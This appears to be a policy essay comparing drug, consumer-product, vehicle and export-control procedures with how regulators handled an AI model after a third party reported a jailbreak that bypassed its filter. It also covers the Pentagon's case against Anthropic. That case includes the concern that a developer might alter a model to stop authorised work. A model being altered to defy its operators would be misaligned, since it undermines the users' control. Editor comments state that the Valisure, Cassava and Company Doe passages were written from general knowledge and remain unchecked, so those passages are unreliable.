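Because the FDA depends on makers for data, it is useful for outsiders to check that data. In the 1970s an expert panel judged the decongestant phenylephrine effective when taken by mouth. Seven of the twelve studies on that question were favourable, and six of those seven came from one company that sold it, DePeau-Wilson reports. Two academics, Randy Hatton and Leslie Hendeles, had to use a freedom of information request to get the unpublished studies. They petitioned the FDA in 2007, and it proposed removing the ingredient in 2024.

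The FDA moved faster on a related decongestant, phenylpropanolamine, when Yale researchers linked it to strokes in 2000. This time a company, Wyeth, disputed the evidence. It petitioned in 2006, arguing that the FDA's proposal to reclassify the ingredient rested on one flawed study. Matthees (2011), in *FDA Denies Citizen Petition Requesting PPA Reclassification*, reports that the agency rejected the petition five years later because the evidence as a whole did not show the ingredient to be safe. Since the makers still had to show safety, Wyeth could lose even if it was right about the study.

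Valisure, a Connecticut company that tested medicines and sold them through its own pharmacy, had a commercial interest in finding bad ones. In September 2019 it petitioned the FDA over ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac. It reported that a single tablet contained more than three million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen for which the FDA's daily limit was 96 nanograms.

The FDA found that Valisure's test was unsuitable for ranitidine, because it heated the sample to 130°C and the drug produces NDMA when heated. The agency itself had published the test for other drugs. It developed a test without that heating and found far less NDMA, with acceptable amounts in many samples. But its later tests showed that NDMA also built up in ordinary storage, and faster in warm conditions. In April 2020 the FDA asked every manufacturer to withdraw ranitidine, a request that FDA lawyers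 still cite as an example of quick informal action.

Valisure was therefore badly wrong about the amount but right that the drug was unstable. Officials would have told patients that each tablet held 30,000 times the daily limit if they had accepted its number, and would have left an unstable drug on sale if they had rejected the petition because of the faulty test. Valisure also gained financially from a whistleblower suit it brought against GSK, which had sold Zantac. GSK agreed in 2024 to settle the suit for $70 million without admitting liability.

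In March 2024 Valisure petitioned again, over acne treatments containing benzoyl peroxide. It said they could form benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 800 times the FDA's limit. Its highest readings came from products it had kept at 50°C for more than two weeks. The FDA ran its own tests on 95 products and announced a year later that more than 90% had little or no detectable benzene. Companies recalled six products after those tests, and the agency warned that unvalidated methods can give inaccurate results.

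Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have an even more obvious motive. In August 2021 a lawyer petitioned the FDA to halt trials of simufilam, Cassava Sciences' experimental Alzheimer's drug, on behalf of clients who had bet against the company. The lawyer alleged that some of the research behind the drug was manipulated. The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 because its petition procedure does not cover requests to open an investigation. It did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

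In September 2024, Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that it had misled investors about a clinical trial. The SEC alleged that the company had left out results showing no measurable improvement in patients' memory. Cassava neither admitted nor denied this. Simufilam then failed in a large trial that November. Neither event proves every claim in the petition, and a drug can fail without anyone having manipulated data. But the short sellers' profit motive would have been a poor reason to ignore their claims.

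### What a petitioner has to swear to

Brand-name drug companies have a financial interest in keeping out cheaper generic copies, and they used to delay these copies by petitioning the FDA about supposed safety problems shortly before approval. In 2007, Congress added subsection (q) to 21 U.S.C. 355, which bars the FDA from delaying a generic because of such a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must also answer the petition within a fixed time, now 150 days.

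The FDA cannot consider such a petition unless the signer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it includes everything it relies on and representative information known to the petitioner that hurts its case. In the same certification, the signer must confirm having taken reasonable steps to find out about such unfavourable information, say when the petitioner first learned of the facts, and name anyone paying for the petition.

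The date makes it harder to hold back a complaint until it would hurt a rival most. The unfavourable information is even more useful, because it gives the FDA some of what a biased source would prefer to leave out.

*Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016), by Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, reports that brand-name companies filed about nine in ten of these petitions between 2011 and 2015, and that the FDA denied about nine in ten. The denials show that the certificate has not stopped weak petitions, so the FDA still has to examine each one. They do not prove bad faith, since a company can be mistaken about a rival's product.

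The rule is also narrow. Valisure and the lawyer who petitioned against Cassava both used the ordinary petition procedure. Petitioners using that procedure must disclose unfavourable information but not who is paying them. Short sellers can therefore face weaker disclosure rules than a drug company that wants to delay a competitor.

### Applying the drug rules to AI models

The FDA's better decisions suggest that a regulator should accept evidence from anyone, whatever the motive, but should measure or recalculate the danger itself before acting. It should then compare the result with those for similar products and publish the numbers. In an emergency it can hold the full hearing later, as Califano did, but his order was based on work that other people could examine.

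This would be harder for officials to do with AI, partly because there is no agreed test. NDMA is a single chemical that laboratories can measure, yet one choice of method produced an enormous reading from a small amount. Jailbreak testers have to decide how many attempts to make, which other models to try and how much help counts as dangerous. If the government sets those rules after seeing the accusation, it can easily choose rules that confirm the accusation.

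AI models also change much faster than drugs. A phenformin tablet sold in October was the same as one sold in April, so old data still applied. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's filter within three weeks, so Amazon's original results no longer described the product on sale. This speed helps the developer too, since it may be able to repair its model, while a drug company can only warn people about a drug.

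The hardest difference between drugs and AI models is that people do damage with a model on purpose. Califano could multiply a death rate by the number of users, and doctors report injured patients, but attackers do not report their successes, and there is nothing to count before the first serious attack. An official would have to forecast what criminals and foreign governments might do, using intelligence that may have to stay secret. A warning label would not deter attackers, and a 90-day wind-down would give them 90 days to use the model.

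Most of Fable 5's users, however, were not attackers and were more like phenformin's patients. Califano kept the drug available to the few who needed it most. Lutnick did something similar on 26 June, when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but for the two weeks before that, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

Califano's test also depends on there being an ordinary process. He had to ask how much harm would occur before a normal withdrawal proceeding could finish, and whether that proceeding would probably also take the drug off the market. American law has no normal withdrawal process for an AI model, and the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so developers don't have to file the proof of safety that a drug maker does. In June, officials had no slower procedure to compare with the emergency order, and Anthropic had no scheduled hearing at which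 to challenge it.

<!-- Note to editor: the source pages did not cover Valisure, Cassava or the 355(q) certification and petition data. Those passages are written from general knowledge and need checking against sources before publication. -->

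## Product and vehicle recalls: notice, accuracy and the courts

Most consumer products, like AI models, go on sale in the United States without government approval, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household goods, usually learns of a danger after a product has hurt someone. If the company resists a recall, the agency has to make the case for one. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 sets out the steps the agency must take first.

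### From the first report to a court order

The process usually starts with the companies. Under section 15(b) of the act (*15 USC 2064*), a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately inform" CPSC once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The company must report even if it isn't sure, unless it knows that someone else has already given the agency enough information.

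A shop has to report a serious flaw in a product even if it owns shares in the manufacturer or sells a competing brand. A similar rule for AI would have required a cloud host like Amazon to report a serious flaw in Fable 5 to a designated agency, rather than whichever official it happened to be dealing with. Officials would have had less reason to question Amazon's motives, but they would have needed to check its claims just as much.

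CPSC usually cannot name the product straight away. Under section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, it must normally send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before publishing anything that would identify the company, and give it a reasonable chance to comment. CPSC must also take "reasonable steps" to make sure the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the company asks, CPSC has to print the company's comments alongside its own statement.

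A company that thinks a document is inaccurate can object. If CPSC disagrees, it must give another five days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal court to block publication. The court may do so if CPSC failed to take the reasonable steps, so a company can win by showing that the agency was careless, without proving that its product is safe. CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. If CPSC later discovers that it published inaccurate or misleading information, it must publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original disclosure.

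Before it can force a recall, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must offer a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the hearing is open to consumers and their organisations as well as to the company. While the case is under way, CPSC can ask a court for a preliminary injunction to stop distribution of the product.

Section 12 lets CPSC act faster against a product that poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", by suing in federal court without first holding its own hearing. The judge can order a public warning, a recall, a repair or a refund, temporarily or permanently, and CPSC can also ask the court to seize the goods. Once CPSC has sued, the notice rules in section 6(b) no longer apply to that product.

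Califano could suspend phenformin and Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 on their own authority, whereas CPSC's commissioners have to persuade a judge. But Califano weighed what patients would lose, while CPSC can sue under section 12 without comparing the costs and benefits of a recall.

### The Peloton warning

In April 2021 CPSC used its power to shorten the notice period against Peloton, which made the $4,300 Tread+ treadmill. The machine could pull children, pets and objects under its rear roller. Peloton (2021) says that it learned in March that a child had died and told CPSC within a day. On 18 March its chief executive, John Foley, wrote to owners reminding them to keep children away.

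In a letter of 13 April, Schakowsky (2021), who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, pointed out that somebody had reported a three-year-old's brain injury involving the treadmill to CPSC's public database in February. She asked whether section 6(b) was slowing the agency down. Engadget's *Peloton opposes US demand for Tread+ recall following child injuries* relays a Washington Post report that officials spent about a week negotiating the wording of a warning with Peloton. CPSC also had to subpoena some customers' contact details, which Peloton had withheld on privacy grounds.

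On 17 April CPSC told households with children to stop using the Tread+ immediately. It cited 39 incidents, including the death, and published a video. It also printed a summary of Peloton's reply, which called the warning "inaccurate and misleading".

Peloton's customers could read the company's argument and CPSC's on the same page. Peloton did not deny that the incidents had happened, but argued that the treadmill met the applicable safety standards and was safe if owners followed the instructions, which included removing the key needed to start the machine. CPSC pointed out in its warning that in at least one incident a parent was apparently running on the treadmill at the time, so locking it after use would not have helped.

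Peloton dropped its opposition 18 days later, on 5 May, and announced the recall with CPSC (2021). By then, reported incidents had passed 70. Foley apologised and said the company had made a mistake in resisting.

Peloton apparently had much more evidence in its own files. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) says that the company began receiving reports in December 2018 and had more than 150, including 13 injuries and the death, by the time it reported to the agency. This count and the one in the warning may not cover quite the same kinds of incident, but if anything the warning, which Peloton called misleading, understated the problem. The case also shows the weakness of a duty to report, because the company with the most evidence kept it to itself for about two years and the penalty came 20 months after the recall.

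### Whether the notice rule costs too much time

Robert Adler, then acting chairman of the CPSC, called section 6(b) a "gag order" that forces the agency to negotiate with companies, often for weeks, before it can issue any safety warning (Adler, 2021, *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*). He added that no other federal health and safety agency faces such a restriction.

Public Citizen describes a worse case, in which CPSC issued a general warning about infant sleepers without naming the Fisher-Price sleepers, although it knew of numerous deaths linked to that product. Public Citizen thinks section 6(b) was the likely reason. Parents who owned one could read the warning and not realise it was about theirs.

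After Peloton refused a recall, Schakowsky and two other Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the section, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Peloton reverses on recall. Killing and hurting kids isn't a great look* (2021). The column goes too far in claiming that CPSC in effect needs a company's permission to warn the public. CPSC can overrule the company, which then has to convince a judge. Still, the threat of a lawsuit may lead a small agency to water down a warning, which would give the company almost as much control as a veto.

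Supporters of the rule think companies need it because the agency makes mistakes. Gentine (2019), in *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information*, defended these "limited but vital protections" after CPSC mistakenly disclosed sensitive company information. Wahba (2021), in *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*, reported that Peloton's shares fell 10% on the first trading day after the warning. A company that CPSC named by mistake could suffer a similar fall, and a retraction might not reverse it.

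The Peloton case is weaker evidence against section 6(b) than Adler suggests. Thirty days passed between Foley's letter and the warning, but the reported talks about wording took only about a week. CPSC was still investigating, and it could have shortened the notice period earlier. The case of the sleepers is a stronger argument for reform, because the agency apparently knew about the deaths and still did not name the product.

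### A third party's report in court

Congress also told CPSC to run the public database in which the brain injury appeared. Consumers, doctors and government agencies can send in reports, and the manufacturer can object before publication. *15 USC 2055a* requires the agency to tell users clearly that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the database's contents.

In 2011 a manufacturer sued under the name "Company Doe" to keep one of these reports out of the database. A local government agency had linked an infant's death to the company's product. CPSC revised the report after the company objected, but still planned to publish it. In July 2012 a federal judge in Maryland, Alexander Williams, blocked publication despite the standard warning about accuracy. He ruled that the evidence did not connect the product to the death closely enough, so the report would mislead readers.

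The agency that sent the report had no obvious commercial reason to blame the product, but that did not guarantee the report was accurate. The judge's objection would also apply to some claims about AI. For example, a report that a hacker used Claude would not by itself show that Claude made the hacker more capable.

Williams had heard the whole case under seal, so the public could not learn which product was involved. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the sealing violated the public's right of access to the courts and ordered the record unsealed. The company was Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

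### A short seller's petition against Tesla

Brian Sparks asked regulators to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 made since 2013, alleging that the cars sometimes accelerated by themselves. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Pushes Back on Call for Probe; Denies Unintended Acceleration in Vehicles* (2020) cites a CNBC report that he was betting against Tesla's shares at the time. Like the short sellers who petitioned the FDA over a drug, he stood to gain if regulators believed him. Tesla called the petition "completely false" and pointed out that a short seller had brought it.

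Sparks (2019), in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, relied mainly on complaints that drivers had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. He counted 109 complaints about Teslas over roughly 757,000 vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one car on the road for one year), or 14.4 per 100,000 vehicle-years. For a comparison group of other cars, he counted 41 complaints over about 4.2 million vehicle-years, or about one per 100,000.

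The gap is large, but Sparks chose the comparison cars himself, and a complaint shows only what a driver believed happened. News coverage of earlier Tesla crashes could also have prompted more owners to complain. Sparks acknowledged that only Tesla had the data to determine the cause of many crashes.

His first letter, sent in September 2019, lacked his name and address, so NHTSA did not treat it as a valid petition. He filed again in December, and the agency opened its review on 13 January 2020. He eventually submitted 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains how the agency tested his three main arguments.

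| Sparks's argument | What NHTSA examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| So many complaints must mean a serious malfunction | Recorded data from 118 crashes | Drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake |
| A faulty switch made one car's brake pedal act as an accelerator | The car's log, crash recorder and video | The brake switch had worked normally |
| A parked car drove off with nobody inside | The car's log and an interview with the owner | The motors were off, and the car had probably slid down a snowy driveway |

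In 97% of the crashes with available data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% the driver didn't brake, and in the rest the driver braked less than a second before impact. About half of the crashes happened during the driver's first six months with the car. NHTSA closed the case on 8 January 2021, just under a year after opening it, and refused to start a full defect investigation.

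The second argument failed partly because it relied on data that Tesla had reported incorrectly. Ronald Belt, an outside engineer, had based his theory on a crash report that showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up, because Tesla's reporting software had reversed the sign of the acceleration figures. NHTSA noticed that the figures conflicted with the recorded speed, and Tesla confirmed and corrected the error. An outsider working alone from the maker's data might never have spotted it.

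NHTSA also relied heavily on Tesla, which supplied logs, video and circuit designs. The agency compared each car's log with its crash recorder, but both took their accelerator readings from the same pedal sensors, so a sensor fault could put the same error in both records. NHTSA thought such a fault very unlikely because each pedal has two independent sensors and a separate processor that checks them.

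NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021) blames the wrong pedal "in every instance in which event data was available". The agency reviewed 217 crashes, including 14 it had added to Sparks's list, and had no recorded data for 99 of the 217. If the 118 with data were a random sample, the 3/n rule would still allow for a fault in up to about 2.5% of the rest.

NHTSA's denial did not mention Sparks's financial interest. The agency did not need to mention it, because it could check his claims against data the cars had recorded.

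In March 2023 another petitioner, Costas Lakafossis, argued that Tesla's controls make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal, which would explain the same crashes without any electrical fault. NHTSA rejected this petition too, after reviewing its own files and information from Lakafossis and Tesla. The review took three years and covered about two million vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026).

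### What would work for AI models

A government could adopt the notice rule for AI with a much shorter deadline. In June, officials could have sent Anthropic a copy of Amazon's report on the night they received it. This would have revealed little, since Anthropic already knew about the finding, and the company could have spent the next day answering the report itself.

Repeating a jailbreak on the model in question and a few rivals would count as reasonable steps. This should take far less time than NHTSA's review, because testers can rerun a prompt, unlike a crash. CAISI would have to rely on a voluntary agreement to get the developer's logs, whereas NHTSA formally requested Tesla's records.

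A duty to retract, like the one in section 6(b), would also be useful, because an agency would have to correct the record if it had been wrong. Lutnick lifted the controls without saying whether the original alarm had been justified. Section 12 is also a precedent for taking an emergency order to a judge first, though this would work only if a judge could see secret evidence within hours.

Public warnings would be much less useful for AI. Parents who hear about a dangerous treadmill can unplug it, but victims of an AI-assisted hack may never have used the model and cannot switch it off. A detailed warning could also tell attackers what to look for. A jailbreak posted online can reach attackers around the world in an afternoon, so an official may have to act before the developer has finished its reply.

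On the other hand, a developer can withdraw a hosted model far more easily than a manufacturer can recover thousands of treadmills. Anthropic switched off both of its models in one evening and could have switched them back on just as quickly. A suspension of a day or two while someone tests the claim would therefore do much less damage than a product recall. But a developer cannot recall a model like Kimi K2.7 once people have downloaded it, no matter how much notice the developer gets.

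How long officials can wait also depends on who already knows the jailbreak. There is no sign that Amazon's method was public on 12 June, so officials probably had some time to test it, though not necessarily long, since someone else might find it too. A sensible rule might allow a few hours' notice when a jailbreak is already circulating and a few days when only the finder, the developer and the government know how it works.

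<!-- Note to editor: the source pages did not cover the Company Doe litigation or who may submit reports to the CPSC database. Those passages are written from general knowledge and need checking against sources before publication. -->

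## Sanctions, export controls and security listings

Lutnick acted against Fable 5 under export control law, rather than a safety law like those for drugs and treadmills. Congress wrote export control law to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign enemies. Under export control and financial sanctions laws, officials can often act on a secret file without a prior hearing, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them.

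These rules make sense for the cases they were built for. A terrorist financier with a week's notice would empty his accounts, and showing him the file could expose an informant. Judges also know less than officials about foreign armies. But officials can use the same powers against an American company, based on a test of its product by another company.

### How much evidence officials need

The Treasury office that runs most American sanctions needs only "reason to believe" that someone meets the criteria in a presidential order. It can rely on press reports, hearsay and classified material, and can show the classified part to a judge without showing it to the target. The Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in Texas, challenged this after the Treasury froze its assets in December 2001 over alleged support for Hamas. An appeals court ruled for the government in 2003 and accepted both hearsay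 and intelligence as evidence.

Even a target that proves the process was unfair may gain little. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity. An appeals court later held that the Treasury should have explained its reasons properly and considered either giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the file. The court still upheld the designation because it thought a fairer process would not have changed the result.

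The Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans cannot freely supply, has a somewhat stricter standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) describes it as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. American courts use similar words for the standard a police officer must meet before stopping and frisking someone. The officer must be able to point to more than a hunch, but does not have to be right.

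Companies can hardly enforce that standard, though. Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, sued after Commerce listed one of its subsidiaries over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In 2022 an appeals court rejected its request to block the listing. Congress had exempted these decisions from ordinary review, so Esquel had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers. Showing that Commerce's evidence was weak would not have been enough.

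European courts require more from governments. The United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for him in 2008 because nobody had told him why he was listed. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons from the UN, considered his reply and kept him on the list.

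The court ruled against the Commission again in July 2013, in the judgment known as Kadi II. It held that the authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and that the target does not have to disprove them. Judges must check that at least one reason is substantiated and is sufficient by itself to justify the listing. Most of the reasons given to Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had relied on the UN's summary and had no evidence to support them.

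The judgment also allows officials to keep secret evidence from the target if they have good grounds, but not from the court. The judges can then look for a compromise, such as showing the target a summary, and can give the evidence less weight because the target had no chance to answer it.

| Power | What officials must have | What a court can examine |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | "Reason to believe" that the target meets the criteria | The file, including secret parts, with great deference |
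| US Entity List | "Specific and articulable facts" | Mainly whether Commerce exceeded its powers |
| "Is informed" letter of June 2026 | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Mainly whether Commerce exceeded its powers |
| EU sanctions after Kadi II | At least one substantiated reason that is enough by itself | The evidence, including secret evidence |

None of these powers requires officials to hold a hearing before they first act. Kadi II imposes stricter requirements afterwards, once someone asks to see the evidence.

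### The legal basis of the June letter

"Is informed" letters usually concern particular buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has regularly used them to require chip companies to get licences before supplying specific customers in China. Commerce keeps the letters private, and a wider public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national in the world.

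Lutnick relied on 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a January 2021 rule. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, demand a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that the rule carried out an instruction from Congress to restrict Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services. The rule does not define an unacceptable risk or require BIS to state any facts.

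The rule defines the forbidden use quite narrowly. It applies only when the product helps to develop, make, operate, maintain or repair certain military items in support of an armed force's intelligence or reconnaissance service. A criminal gang that used Fable 5 to hack a hospital would fall outside the rule, however much damage it did.

Amazon's report could therefore supply only part of the case. Its researchers could show that the bypass worked and what Fable 5 then produced. Officials also needed some reason to think that a foreign military intelligence service would obtain the model and use it for that kind of work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. By contrast, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that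 the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick a factual basis for finding such a risk, but says a licence requirement for foreigners from every country has no precedent.

A licence application would have been a poor way to contest the finding. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. If Anthropic knew of none, it would have had to leave that part empty and persuade BIS that the risk did not exist. The European court said Kadi should not be put in that position.

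Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce impose "interim controls" on emerging technology, including through an "is informed" letter. But under the U.S. Code, this power applies to technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, through a process involving several departments and public comment. In that process, the government must consider how far other countries have developed the same technology and whether controls would stop it spreading.

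This is much closer to the evidence Anthropic wanted officials to examine, since Kimi K2.7 comes from China. Kessler's view that "is informed" letters need no interagency review may be right for section 744.22. It is harder to reconcile with section 4817, unless the government had identified models like Fable 5 earlier. The government has not cited any such finding.

### Whether using a model is an export

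Both legal grounds hold only if someone who types a question to Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export. This is doubtful, because the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the computers that run it. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would look much more like a transfer of technology than answering a customer's question does.

BIS long took the narrower view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

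One of the government's two reasonable replies is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay questions whether this is enough to make access an export. With great effort, engineers can also reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

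The other reply is that the model's answers might count as technology if they help someone build a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein, a law professor who considers the government's authority at least plausible, adds that if such answers count, a ban on all access would depend on whether Anthropic's filters reliably stopped them.

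If a court accepted that theory, Amazon's evidence would help determine whether Commerce had any power over ordinary users. A narrow bypass that produced only routine debugging help would be a weak basis for that power. But in his letter, Lutnick named the models without identifying any dangerous answers or any controlled items those answers would help someone make.

### No ordinary review, and no ruling

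A company that disputes a federal agency's evidence normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside arbitrary decisions. But *Administrative procedure*, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts export controls from the act's rules on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review, except in a few proceedings, such as some over penalties.

A judge can still hear claims that an order breaks the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress allowed, which would include the argument over whether using a model is an export. But a judge might well decide that question without asking whether Amazon's finding was right.

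Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had employees in Canada, so the order affected it even apart from the worldwide shutdown. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has exempted from some trade controls. Section 4817 also contains that exemption.

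Legion dropped the case after the controls ended and access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on these questions. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for a client, and "without evidence" is an overstatement, since officials had Amazon's report. But the lawsuit ended before the government had to produce the report in court.

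The same could easily happen again. The firm's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, in which Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic's promises therefore look much more like conditions than its announcement suggested. Lutnick did not say what would count as a breach, or offer notice, a hearing or an appeal.

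### When judges looked at the file

The Pentagon keeps lists of companies that it considers part of China's military effort. Unlike "is informed" letters, these listings are open to ordinary judicial review, so a listed company can make the Pentagon show a judge its evidence.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, successfully challenged its listing in court. The Pentagon had listed it in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the Pentagon's case rested mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award its founder, Lei Jun, had won as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". About 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, and ordinary consumer electronics companies also invest in 5G and AI.

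In March 2021 Contreras blocked the listing while the case continued, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi. Both facts the Pentagon had cited were true, but they did not distinguish Xiaomi from many companies it had not listed. Contreras did not need any knowledge of military intelligence to see this.

Later companies have found it harder. By then Congress had passed a new law with a broader definition of a Chinese military company. The Pentagon used it in January 2024 to list Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon took it off the list and immediately put it back with a new explanation, which let the government improve its case after seeing the company's objections. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025.

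Friedman also ruled on DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, in September 2025. DJI said it had tried for more than a year to discuss its listing before it sued. Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including its claim that the Chinese Communist Party owned or controlled the company. But he kept DJI on the list because he found enough evidence that it had received a form of state recognition that brings benefits, and that its drones had substantial military uses.

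DJI objected that the remaining reasons would apply equally to many companies the Pentagon had not listed. That argument had helped Xiaomi, but Friedman gave the Pentagon wide discretion over whom to list. Hesai and DJI both appealed.

The result for DJI is fairly close to Kadi II, which also allows a listing to stand on one good reason. This rule stops officials from relying on many weak allegations, but it also gives them a reason to include as many allegations as possible in the hope that one holds up.

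### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar test in a dispute that began before Fable 5 existed. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept or be designated a supply chain risk. He also threatened to declare the company essential and compel it to provide its services.

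Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth signs a formal determination against Anthropic |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California provisionally blocks one designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the other |
| Early June | The Pentagon reaffirms its decision |
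| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Anthropic had to file its challenge in Washington before it received the full determination. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) dates the filing to 9 March. According to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026), it had received a notice by email five days earlier but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

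The government offered little evidence for its actions against Anthropic. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. According to the order, the Pentagon later gave up its main argument, that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after delivering it to a national security system. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

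The Pentagon's remaining argument was about "trust". It said it could not rely on a company that criticised it in the press to protect the integrity of the company's models. Lin contrasted this with the Pentagon's own record. Its security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody there had identified a supply chain risk before 2 March. Shortly after announcing the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

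Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She saw no urgency that would have justified skipping advance notice. The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

The Washington court, considering the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases, came to nearly the opposite view. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to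 stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

The Washington judges also drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum. The judges disagreed partly because the two laws differ and partly because they had different ideas about what counts as evidence against one company. Lin saw a weakness common to all AI models as no reason for the Pentagon to single out Anthropic's. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao treated the model's unpredictability as a reason for concern in itself. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

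Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the decision "a spectacular overreach". She dissented in September.

Lin's reading seems better on the facts she describes, because a risk that every supplier shares cannot explain a ban on only one of them. But the majority had a point that her critics also make. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the administration, argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, but much weaker proof that Anthropic would sabotage a model it had already sold.

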